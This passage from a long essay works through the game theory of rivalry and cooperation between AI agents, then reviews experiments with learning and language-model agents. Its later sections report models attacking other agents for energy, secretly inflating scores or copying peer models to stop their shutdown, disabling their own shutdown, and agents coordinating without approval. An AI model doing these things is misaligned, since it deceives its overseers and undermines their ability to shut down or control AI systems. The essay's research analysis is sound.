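So concern for the other agent leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the opposed part. A weight of s multiplies the opposed part by 1 − 2s, so a weight of 0.25 halves it and a weight of 0.5 removes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2.5 in the opposed part and loses 0.5 in the shared part. Defecting stops being worthwhile once 1 − 2s falls below 0.2, which again puts the threshold at s = 0.4.

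This explains why moderate concern doesn't change how agents with completely opposed goals behave. If the payoffs always add up to the same number, the shared part is the same in every outcome. Shrinking the opposed part makes each agent care less about winning, but its choices still affect nothing else it cares about. A chess player that gave its opponent's result a weight of 0.49 would still play to win. Moderate concern affects agents' choices only when those choices change the total, as when fighting wastes steel.

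Even when agents agree to maximize their total payoff, each agent's strength in the opposed part of the game determines how much of the joint gain it keeps. In an example in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), the outcome with the highest total gives one player 600 and the other 80, so the shared part is 340 each. In the opposed part, the first player can guarantee itself 100. The proposed division is therefore 440 and 240, so the first player pays the second 160.

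All this requires payoffs in a common unit. Kalai and Kalai assume that players can transfer utility to each other, as people transfer money. A clip maker and a steel collector would first have to agree how many clips are worth a ton of steel, and a different exchange rate would change which part of their game counted as shared.

### How much self-interest can agents keep?

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) define a game's selfishness level as the smallest multiple, α, of the total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the outcome with the highest total an equilibrium. For each way a player could gain by abandoning that outcome, they divide the player's gain by the fall in the total. The selfishness level is the largest of these ratios.

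In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player that defects against a cooperator gains 2, while the total payoff falls by 1, from 6 to 5. The selfishness level is therefore 2/1, or 2. In the paper's conversion, a selfishness level of α corresponds to a weight of α/(1 + 2α) on the other player's payoff. Here that weight is 2/5, the same 0.4 as before.

For some games, no multiple is large enough. Suppose the agents in the contest both spend nothing and split the 100 units evenly. Either could then win everything by spending a tiny amount, gaining almost 50 units while the total barely falls. The ratio of that gain to the fall in the total has no upper limit, which is why spending in the contest reaches zero only at s = 0.5. Apt and Schäfer also find an infinite selfishness level for their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which users of a shared resource each take too much.

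Adding agents can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on the game. In one many-player prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator benefits every other player, so cooperation does more good in a larger group and the selfishness level falls. In one public goods game, players pay into a fund that multiplies the money and divides it equally. As the group grows, each contributor gets back a smaller share of its own payment, so the temptation to free ride rises.

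A finite selfishness level guarantees only that the best outcome can be one equilibrium among several. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test, under which cooperating must be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. The agents sign a contract to keep a fixed share of their future rewards and give away the rest, so they don't need to care about each other.

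In a two-player prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. Neither player has a reason to defect if each keeps no more than three quarters of its rewards and gives the rest to the other. When each cooperator's benefit is divided among all the other players, the share a player can keep falls to three fifths with three players and a quarter with ten. But if each player's choice affects only one neighbor, a player can keep three quarters however large the group is, provided it gives the rest only to the agent whose choice affects it. A clip maker in a large economy might therefore need to be tied only to the few agents that could seriously harm it.

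A reward-sharing contract still needs enforcement, and an agent may not want to sign it. In Chicken, an agent that expects its opponent to give way can take the largest payoff without sharing anything. Willis and colleagues conclude that no such contract is rational to sign under every belief an agent might have about its opponent.

### What learning agents do when they share rewards

For years, researchers have given learning agents some concern for others. Willis and colleagues review older work in which a bonus proportional to the group's average reward helped agents reach the better equilibrium in a stag hunt. Another method they review penalized agents for earning less than average. This could support cooperation if agents could punish one another, because the penalty made them want to punish anyone who got ahead selfishly.

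In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much sharing was enough for agents that learn by trial and error. They used three games from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent test environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow faster when more are left in the patch and never regrow once the patch is empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if an agent cleans a river.

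The researchers first trained the agents to maximize only their own rewards, adding one agent at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four managed the apples well, but groups of five or more quickly ate them all. The researchers then made each agent split a growing share of its rewards equally with the others, and continued training at each step. The table gives the average total reward near the point where cooperation appeared.

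| Share of its own reward an agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 46% | 208 | |
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |
| 18% | | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues estimate that agents can keep between 29% and 33% in Commons Harvest, and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up. The rest is divided among six other agents, so an agent that keeps 29% values an apple eaten by any one of them about 40% as much as an apple it eats itself. An agent that keeps 25% values it half as much.

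Sharing also changed how the agents divided the work. Before sharing, three agents in one Clean Up group cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. Afterward, one of the three cleaned full-time. It picked no apples and received only its share of everyone else's, so it depended entirely on a contract that the experiment enforced.

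These thresholds are rough because each setting had only five training runs, the results at 33% in Commons Harvest varied widely, and the researchers say longer training might change the estimates. Slightly less sharing also led to cooperation, though more slowly, when the researchers started with agents that had never met others and so hadn't yet learned selfish habits.

In both games, when the researchers trained new agents without the gradual steps, the best results came from sharing just enough of the reward rather than splitting the total equally. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less from a team reward because its own actions have little effect on that reward. It may become a "lazy" agent that receives its share while others do the work. They don't measure laziness directly, but free riding could plausibly survive this way even when all agents are rewarded for the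 same thing.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing slightly reduced the total. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so agents that eat green ones eventually benefit when others eat them too. This gives even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, although the game looks like a conflict between individual and group interests. The agents in the sharing test had already learned to eat green mushrooms while the researchers added players one at a time, so sharing could improve little. Selfish agents trained without adding players gradually ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, although each would have earned more by switching to green.

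### Why agents with the same goal might still fight

The seven agents in Commons Harvest never matched what one agent achieved alone, even when they shared their rewards equally. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh picked apples as it had learned to do by itself. So agents with the same goal can have a reason to keep one another away from a resource. If they all understand this, six will step aside voluntarily, but it is difficult for them to agree on which six.

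Willis and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, where the total reward is highest if exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps three fifths of its reward, there are three equally good equilibria, one for each player that might defect. The defector gets 3 and the cooperators get 2, so every player wants to be the defector, but if all three defect, they get nothing. Tying their goals together completely would remove the rivalry over who defects, but the players would still need a way to choose the defector.

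Agents with the same goal can also compete for resources because they disagree about facts. Suppose two AIs both want as many clips as possible to exist and have 100 kilograms of steel. One makes clips by bending metal and the other by casting it. Both think bending makes 1,000 clips per kilogram. The bending AI thinks casting makes only 500 usable clips per kilogram because so many will crack, while the casting AI thinks it makes 1,500. Unlike Salib's bending and casting AIs, these two want the same thing, but each would still like to control all the steel.

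| | What the bending AI expects | What the casting AI expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They split the steel evenly | 75,000 clips | 125,000 clips |
| It seizes the steel and wastes 10 kilograms doing so | 90,000 clips | 135,000 clips |
| They fight with even odds and waste 10 kilograms | 67,500 clips | 112,500 clips |

Neither AI would start an even fight, but either would seize the steel if it was sure of winning. A disagreement about facts can therefore lead to the same behavior as a difference in goals. The factual disagreement should usually be easier to settle, since each AI could make clips from one kilogram of steel and see how many cracked. That won't work if the cracks take years to appear, or if neither AI trusts the other's measurements.

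Agents with the same goal can still protect themselves against each other if they doubt each other's competence. Suppose a failing power supply can keep only one of two AIs running, and each thinks it has a 90% chance of finishing their factory and the other only a 70% chance. Each then wants to be the one that stays on, and might stockpile electricity or guard its hardware, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. The grid experiments in which both agents had the same goal couldn't show this, because the stronger agent knew exactly how the weaker one would behave.

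A shared goal still makes the conflict much less serious. By the AI's own estimate, losing the power supply to a partner with the same goal lowers the chance of success from 90% to 70%. Losing it to an AI that didn't care about the factory would lower the chance to zero. The AI should therefore be willing to risk much less in a fight with its partner, and should step aside if the partner can show that it is more competent.

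### Goals that agree on average

The researchers who ran the grid experiments warned that two agents' goals can be highly correlated even when the agents disagree about the outcome that matters most. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, which the clip maker values at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The collector gives the first 99 the same values but the last one a value of 0. The correlation between their goals is about 0.94, but if the clip maker can choose the outcome, it will choose the last one, which is the worst for the collector.

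The clip maker would choose the 99th outcome, which is worth only 1 less to it and 99 more to the collector, if it put a weight of just over 1% on the collector's payoff. A tiny amount of real concern can protect the collector when a correlation of 0.94 doesn't, because the concern still applies when the clip maker compares its best options.

### Breaking or exploiting a tie

If one agent cares about another, the second can also extort the first by threatening to harm itself. Suppose the clip maker puts a weight of 0.25 on the collector's payoff, and the collector threatens to burn 100 units of its own steel unless the clip maker hands over 30. Burning the steel would lower the clip maker's payoff by 25. Handing over 30 units would lower it by 22.5, because the clip maker values a quarter of what the collector gains, so it gives up the steel if it believes the threat. A selfish clip maker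 would ignore the threat, so the collector would have no reason to make it.

Reward contracts have a different weakness, since an agent that still cares only about itself benefits from hiding what it earns. If the contract covers steel in the yard, the collector can keep its steel somewhere else. An agent may also prefer to stop handing over reward once its partner has done the work. For example, the apple pickers might stop rewarding the full-time cleaner if the river were already clean and the experiment no longer enforced their contract.

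Developers could try to avoid both problems by training agents on a shared reward from the start. But rewarding two agents for the same total doesn't ensure that they learn to value that total, for the same reason that one objective function could produce one AI that values bending and another that values casting. The agents in Clean Up cooperated while training rewarded them for it, but agents that each valued only their own share would do the same. The difference would show only when one of them had a chance to take more.

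## What have artificial agents done in experiments?

To test Salib's claim properly, an experiment needs agents that each value only their own gains, a resource too scarce for all of them, and a way for one agent to disable another. Few experiments have all three. In Harris and Suo's grids, for example, neither agent could remove the other. Older experiments used agents that learned a game from scratch, while most newer ones use language models.

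### Apples, wolves and ramps

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) came close to the full test with a game called Gathering. Two agents pick apples in the same field, and each gets one point per apple. A picked apple grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

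The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They became highly aggressive and fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit kept the rival out for a long time.

Attacking a rival can gain an agent apples when apples are scarce and the rival stays away long enough. Suppose 20 apples grow every 100 steps and one agent can pick at most 15 in that time. If an agent spends 10 steps attacking its rival and then picks alone for 50, it gets 7.5 apples in those 60 steps, compared with 6 if the two had shared the apples evenly. If the rival returns after only 10 steps, the attacker gets 1.5 apples in 20 steps, compared with 2. If 100 apples grow every 100 steps, both agents can already pick as fast as they are able, so attacking only wastes time.

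Gathering supports the core of Salib's claim. Either agent could do well without the other, and nobody rewarded them for fighting, but they learned to fight when there wasn't enough for both. However, they couldn't talk or make deals, and each learned as if the other were part of the field. The experiment therefore shows that scarcity creates a reason to attack, but it doesn't show whether agents that could bargain would still attack.

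In the same paper's second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt one prey, and both get a reward if both are near the prey when it is caught. The wolves hunted together more often when the reward for a joint capture was larger.

In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents learned to deny their rivals something useful. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the hiders began using the objects around them after about 25 million rounds. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the hiders' shelter. Ten million rounds later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them in place. The hiders got no reward for touching a ramp, and locked the ramps away only because the seekers could use them, much as the clip maker might buy up the steel collector's oil. But hiders and seekers have opposed goals,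 so we would expect them to compete.

Researchers still use Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the agents' strategies for a larger field with about 120 apples. But researchers now more often use a language model as the agent itself. Such a model has habits from its training, so its behavior in an experiment reflects those habits as well as the incentives in the game.

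### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight language models into a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that live off a landscape of resources. An agent uses energy whenever it acts and dies when it runs out. It can move, send messages, share energy, reproduce, or "attack and kill" another agent to take its energy. The instructions don't give the agents any goal, not even survival.

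In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used one unit per turn. In a separate test, one agent was ordered to fetch treasure from beyond a poisoned area and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was in a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
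| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Three of the eight models attacked. One GPT-4o agent told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Other pairs searched for food together until both died.

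These rates are less reliable than they look, because they seem to come from only six trials for each model and condition. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spreads are consistent with six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six after the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". With so few trials, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time even if the added sentence had no effect. The rates of zero are also weak evidence that a model won't attack, since a model that attacks a third of the time would have about a 9% chance of not attacking in any of six trials. The paper's text and table also differ on which condition made Gemini 2.5 Flash attack.

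Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts. I don't think the two tests support that, because the models rank differently on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbor in half the trials but walked into the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison but gave away energy it needed to stay alive. A strong survival instinct should have made Gemini avoid the poison and Claude keep its energy.

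According to the paper, aggression appeared only in the larger models. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are larger than the mini models and never attacked, so size alone can't explain the aggression.

The setup has another weakness as a test of rivalry. Killing the other agent gained the attacker at most 20 units, enough to stand still for about 20 more turns in a world without food. Surviving longer is useful only if help is coming, and the instructions didn't mention any.

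### More hunger, fewer attacks

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food agents needed to survive. The sixteen agents, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a nine-by-nine grid where they could gather, trade, rest, train or attack an agent in the same cell. Each turn, every agent had to give up a fixed amount of food or die.

| Food each agent needs per turn | Attacks | Trades | Turns the game lasted | Survivors |
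| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (first run) | 76 | 11 | 60 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 12 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 60 | 2 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 58 | 1 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 1 |

The hungriest agents made the fewest attacks, which seems to contradict Gathering, but this was partly because they died soonest and had fewer chances to attack. Attacks made up about 9% of all actions when agents needed 7 units of food, and 12% or 13% when they needed 2. So aggression fell a little as food became scarcer, but by much less than the total number of attacks did.

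Food was also scarce in all of these runs. The grid grew 24 units a turn, enough to feed 12 of the 16 agents at the lowest requirement and only 3 at the highest. Even at the lowest requirement, some agents had to die, and each death left more food for the others. Since no run had enough food for everyone, the experiment can't show whether that would have stopped the attacks.

In another run, Pasichnyk let agents reproduce in pairs, and no agent attacked another. Each agent needed only 2 units of food, as in the two runs with the most attacks. A neighbor was now a possible mate as well as a competitor for food, which may explain why there were no attacks. But the grid was smaller and the agents could send messages, so reproduction in pairs may not be the cause. Each setting in these comparisons was also run only once, except the lowest food requirement, which was run twice.

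*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a case that closely fits Salib's argument about self-referential goals. The researchers told some agents to value their own survival and reproduction, but didn't tell them to attack anyone. One of these agents noticed that a neighbor had the same instructions and concluded that the neighbor was therefore its "most dangerous" competitor. It attacked at once and kept attacking, although the neighbor never hit back. The neighbor was trying to arrange joint hunts with a group of more cooperative agents. That group later killed the attacker, which by then had no allies left.

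The two agents had the same written goal, but they became rivals because "my survival" referred to a different agent for each. Attacking was a poor way to survive, however. The researchers picked out this one episode to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how often such agents turn on each other.

### Sabotage that gains nothing

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) compared two goals for agents in the same environment. Five agents, all small language models, earned energy by answering exam questions and spent it on every word they generated. An agent that ran out stopped working until another donated some energy. Each agent was instructed to maximize its own energy in half the runs and the group's total energy in the other half.

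The agents never donated in the basic version of the game when the goal was their own energy. When the goal was the group's energy, one agent used 29% of its turns to donate and ran out of energy in two of five runs. Most of the donations went to the two largest models, which spent more energy than they earned. The donations may not have served the shared goal, since none of the five agents earned as much as it spent when pursuing the group's total, whereas three did when pursuing their own.

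The researchers then added a sabotage option, which let an agent spend 10 units of energy to make one of the day's jobs worthless to anyone who attempted it. One model did this four times when pursuing its own energy, and no other model ever did. The sabotage gained it nothing, because its goal was to have a lot of energy, not more than the others. It also couldn't shut anyone down directly. An agent that cared only about its own energy had no reason to sabotage anything, so the rarity of sabotage is weak evidence that language models would stay peaceful if they had a reason to sabotage others.

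Hansen and colleagues found subtler signs of rivalry in the advice agents gave each other before choosing jobs. Agents seeking energy for themselves more often recommended the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward.

### Emptying a shared pool

Agents can also harm one another by taking too much. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, several language models share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its own version, in which the shared pool holds up to 100 units. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent decides privately how much to take. Whatever is left then doubles, up to 100 units. If the pool falls below 5 units, it collapses permanently. Each agent is instructed to maximize its own long-run harvest.

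Five agents can each take 10 units from the pool of 100 in every round, because the remaining 50 then double to 100. Each agent gets 120 units over 12 rounds. An agent that grabbed the whole pool at the start would get only 100, so even a completely selfish agent would rather share for 12 rounds.

The temptation to take slightly too much is harder to resist. If one agent takes 11 units instead of 10, the pool recovers only to 98, and the group has to take 2 units less in the next round to restore it. If all five agents share that reduction equally, each loses 0.4 units. The agent that took extra still gains 0.6 overall, while the other four lose a total of 1.6. If every agent reasons this way, the pool shrinks and they all lose.

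According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, and most failures came from not working out the long-term effects of taking so much. That suggests poor foresight more than rivalry. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly treats overuse as a coordination failure that defeats the users' own purposes. Some versions of GovSim help agents by telling them what would happen if everyone took as much as they are about to take.

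Newer models still vary a lot. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a harder variant in which the agents can also change their own rules. In one of its games, runs lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Better foresight could reduce this kind of harm, since an agent that understands the pool has a reason to leave some of it alone. But foresight would not protect a rival that the agent could profitably remove. It might even give the agent another reason to remove the rival, since a pool with fewer users lasts longer.

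### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, in a game about contributing to a common fund. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds and chose how many to contribute. The fund grew by 60% and was then divided equally among its members. If all seven used the same fund, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the contributor.

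The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview did this 69% and 51% of the time, respectively, while the four ordinary models never did.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning as well as the paper's title suggests, because all the reasoning models came from one company and differed from the others in more than their reasoning. When o3-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, but its rate of free riding went from 7% to zero and then 30%.

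*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence because it compares the same model with and without extra reasoning. In 100 trials per condition, GPT-4o decided whether to contribute money in a one-round game with four players. It cooperated much less often when it had to reason step by step first, and also when it had to reconsider its first answer. A player in a one-round game earns the most by keeping its money, so careful reasoning could lead a model to do that if it assumes that it should maximize its own payoff.

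Free riding is a mild form of rivalry, since a free rider takes advantage of the others but doesn't try to weaken them. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, agents could also weaken each other. Those that joined a group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people in a similar earlier experiment punished more than they rewarded. The ratio varied widely, from almost no punishments for GPT-4o to 0.88 punishments per reward for the reasoning model o3-mini with high effort.

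Reasoning doesn't always lead to defection when agents meet repeatedly. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested reasoning and ordinary models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation, played generously or showed positive emotions. One reasoning model, matched with a partner that had a bad reputation, explained that it had "exploited" the partner's unexpected cooperation by defecting. Another copied its partner's last move, and people use roughly the same strategies.

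Models can also cooperate where people might prefer them to compete. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models played rival firms deciding how much to produce. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total output of two firms, and production is free. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, both produce 33.3 units and earn about 1,111. If both produce only 25 units, each earns 1,250, and customers pay 50 per unit instead of 33. The models tended to restrict output in this way when their prompts described several rounds and made clear that one firm's gain wasn't automatically the other's loss. The paper reports that the results depend on the prompt and on the model. Neither firm could put the other out of business, so the game doesn't test whether a model would prefer a monopoly.

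Language models have not all behaved the same way in experiments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 38 games and reports that models have become more alike in competitive games, but that how much they cooperate still varies by company and model generation.

### Models that protect other models

The experiments least favorable to Salib's claim gave models an easy chance to let another model be shut down. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a study by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The researchers asked seven recent models to assess another model or manage its files at a fictional company, in situations where doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers did not ask the seven models to protect it.

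All seven models protected the other model from shutdown at significant rates. Some raised its scores, interfered with the shutdown or copied it somewhere safer. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown 99.7% of the time when it had a history of working well with the other model. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly: it refused the task, called the shutdown unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

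The models also protected other models after bad interactions with them, though less often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent will by default want other agents removed. To remove the other model, they only had to do their assigned job, but they took extra steps to avoid removing it.

However, the models had nothing to gain from the shutdown, because they weren't competing for computing power and the survivor didn't inherit anything. Salib's claim is about agents that want the same scarce resources, so these models could have helped each other without contradicting it. In a closer test, researchers would tell the model that its own work would get the other model's computing power after the shutdown.

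A model can also become more protective of itself when another model is present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when another model was present and 1% when it was alone. Rundong Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same pattern in a separate experiment with four models. GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% when it knew about a peer, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. At least one model in Yang's experiment complied fully with the shutdown.

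In one prominent case, agents cooperated in a test that wasn't designed to study cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents running separately in a cyber evaluation coordinated for days without the company's approval. One agent's success didn't clearly come at another's expense, so this is evidence that such agents can work together, but not that they would if they were rivals.

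### Why did the agents behave this way?

Incentives are enough to explain the agents' behavior in Gathering, where they had nothing else to learn from. But incentives don't explain why attack rates ranged from 0% to 83% among the eight language models in the world without food, since all eight faced the same situation. An incentive to take energy matters to a model only if it values its own survival, and the instructions left that choice to each model.

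Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. The researchers who found models protecting each other suggest a similar explanation, since people also write about saving friends and strangers (Fortune, 2026). Imitation probably plays a part in both results, but it could explain murder and rescue equally well, so it doesn't help much in predicting which will happen. The models were all trained on plenty of writing about both, so the way companies trained them afterward may matter more. For example, the researchers in the Fortune report suggest that safety training may have taught models to avoid harm so broadly that they also avoid harming other AIs.

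The scenario may also lead a model to play a particular sort of character. Masumori and Ikegami print an example prompt that lists the agent's parent and descendants, includes a line for who has attacked it, and asks for its "thoughts and feelings". A model could easily take that as the start of a survival story. The peer experiments, with their fictional company and loyal coworker, suggest a different kind of story. However, the researchers also ran the peer scenario in software that companies use to run agents, and Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other model, though the researchers had still written the surrounding story. Even if role-play explains the behavior, that is only partly reassuring, because an agent playing a ruthless survivor still takes the energy.

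Some changes in wording had large effects, but not all for the same reason. When Hansen and colleagues replaced "your own energy" with the group's total, they changed the agents' goal, so any competent agent should have behaved differently. GPT-4o attacked less when it was told that it was in a game, which changed neither its goal nor what it could gain. If that drop is real, the model wasn't simply pursuing energy. In preliminary tests, it made little difference whether the prompt gave agents the option to "attack and kill" or just "attack".

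Wording may matter even more for self-preservation. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that models almost stopped scheming to avoid their own shutdown when prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving a goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told him that her prompts contained no such language, so it can't explain her results, though other details of the scenarios could still have prompted the behavior.

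Finally, agents may cooperate because they come from the same training. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate, mostly in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense if a model expects similar models to make the same choice it does. But similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation. The 16 agents in Pasichnyk's arena all ran on the same model, yet they attacked one another dozens of times, and the agent with the selfish instructions attacked its neighbor because they were alike.

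The table compares the main experiments, with "disable" meaning to kill another agent, shut it down or remove it from play.

| Study | Separate payoffs? | Scarce resources? | Could agents disable each other? | What they did, and how often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leibo and colleagues, Gathering | Yes | Varied | Yes, for a time | Learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted long |
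| *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* | Opposed between teams | No shared supply to use up | No, but they could lock objects away | Hiders learned to lock up the seekers' ramps |
| Masumori and Ikegami, no food | Yes, but no assigned goal | Yes | Yes, permanently | Three of eight models attacked, in 50% to 83% of trials |
| Pasichnyk, survival runs | Yes, but no assigned goal | Yes | Yes, permanently | 19 to 85 attacks and 8 to 29 trades per run |
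| Hansen and colleagues, own-energy goal | Yes | Varied | No, only spoil jobs | Four acts of sabotage in all |
| Hansen and colleagues, group goal | No | Varied | No, only spoil jobs | No sabotage; up to 29% of one agent's actions were donations in the basic version |
| Piatti and colleagues, GovSim | Yes | Yes, if overused | No | Most models exhausted the resource |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yes, with a shared fund | No | No, only fine each other | Free riding 0% to 69% of the time, depending on the model |
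| *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* | Yes | Yes, limited demand or capacity | No | Tended to cooperate, depending on the prompt |
| Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, reported by Kahn | No clear conflict | No | Yes, by doing the assigned task | All seven models protected others, in up to 99.7% of trials |
| OpenAI's agents, reported by Wijk and colleagues | Not clearly rivalrous | Not clearly | Not tested | Coordinated over several days |
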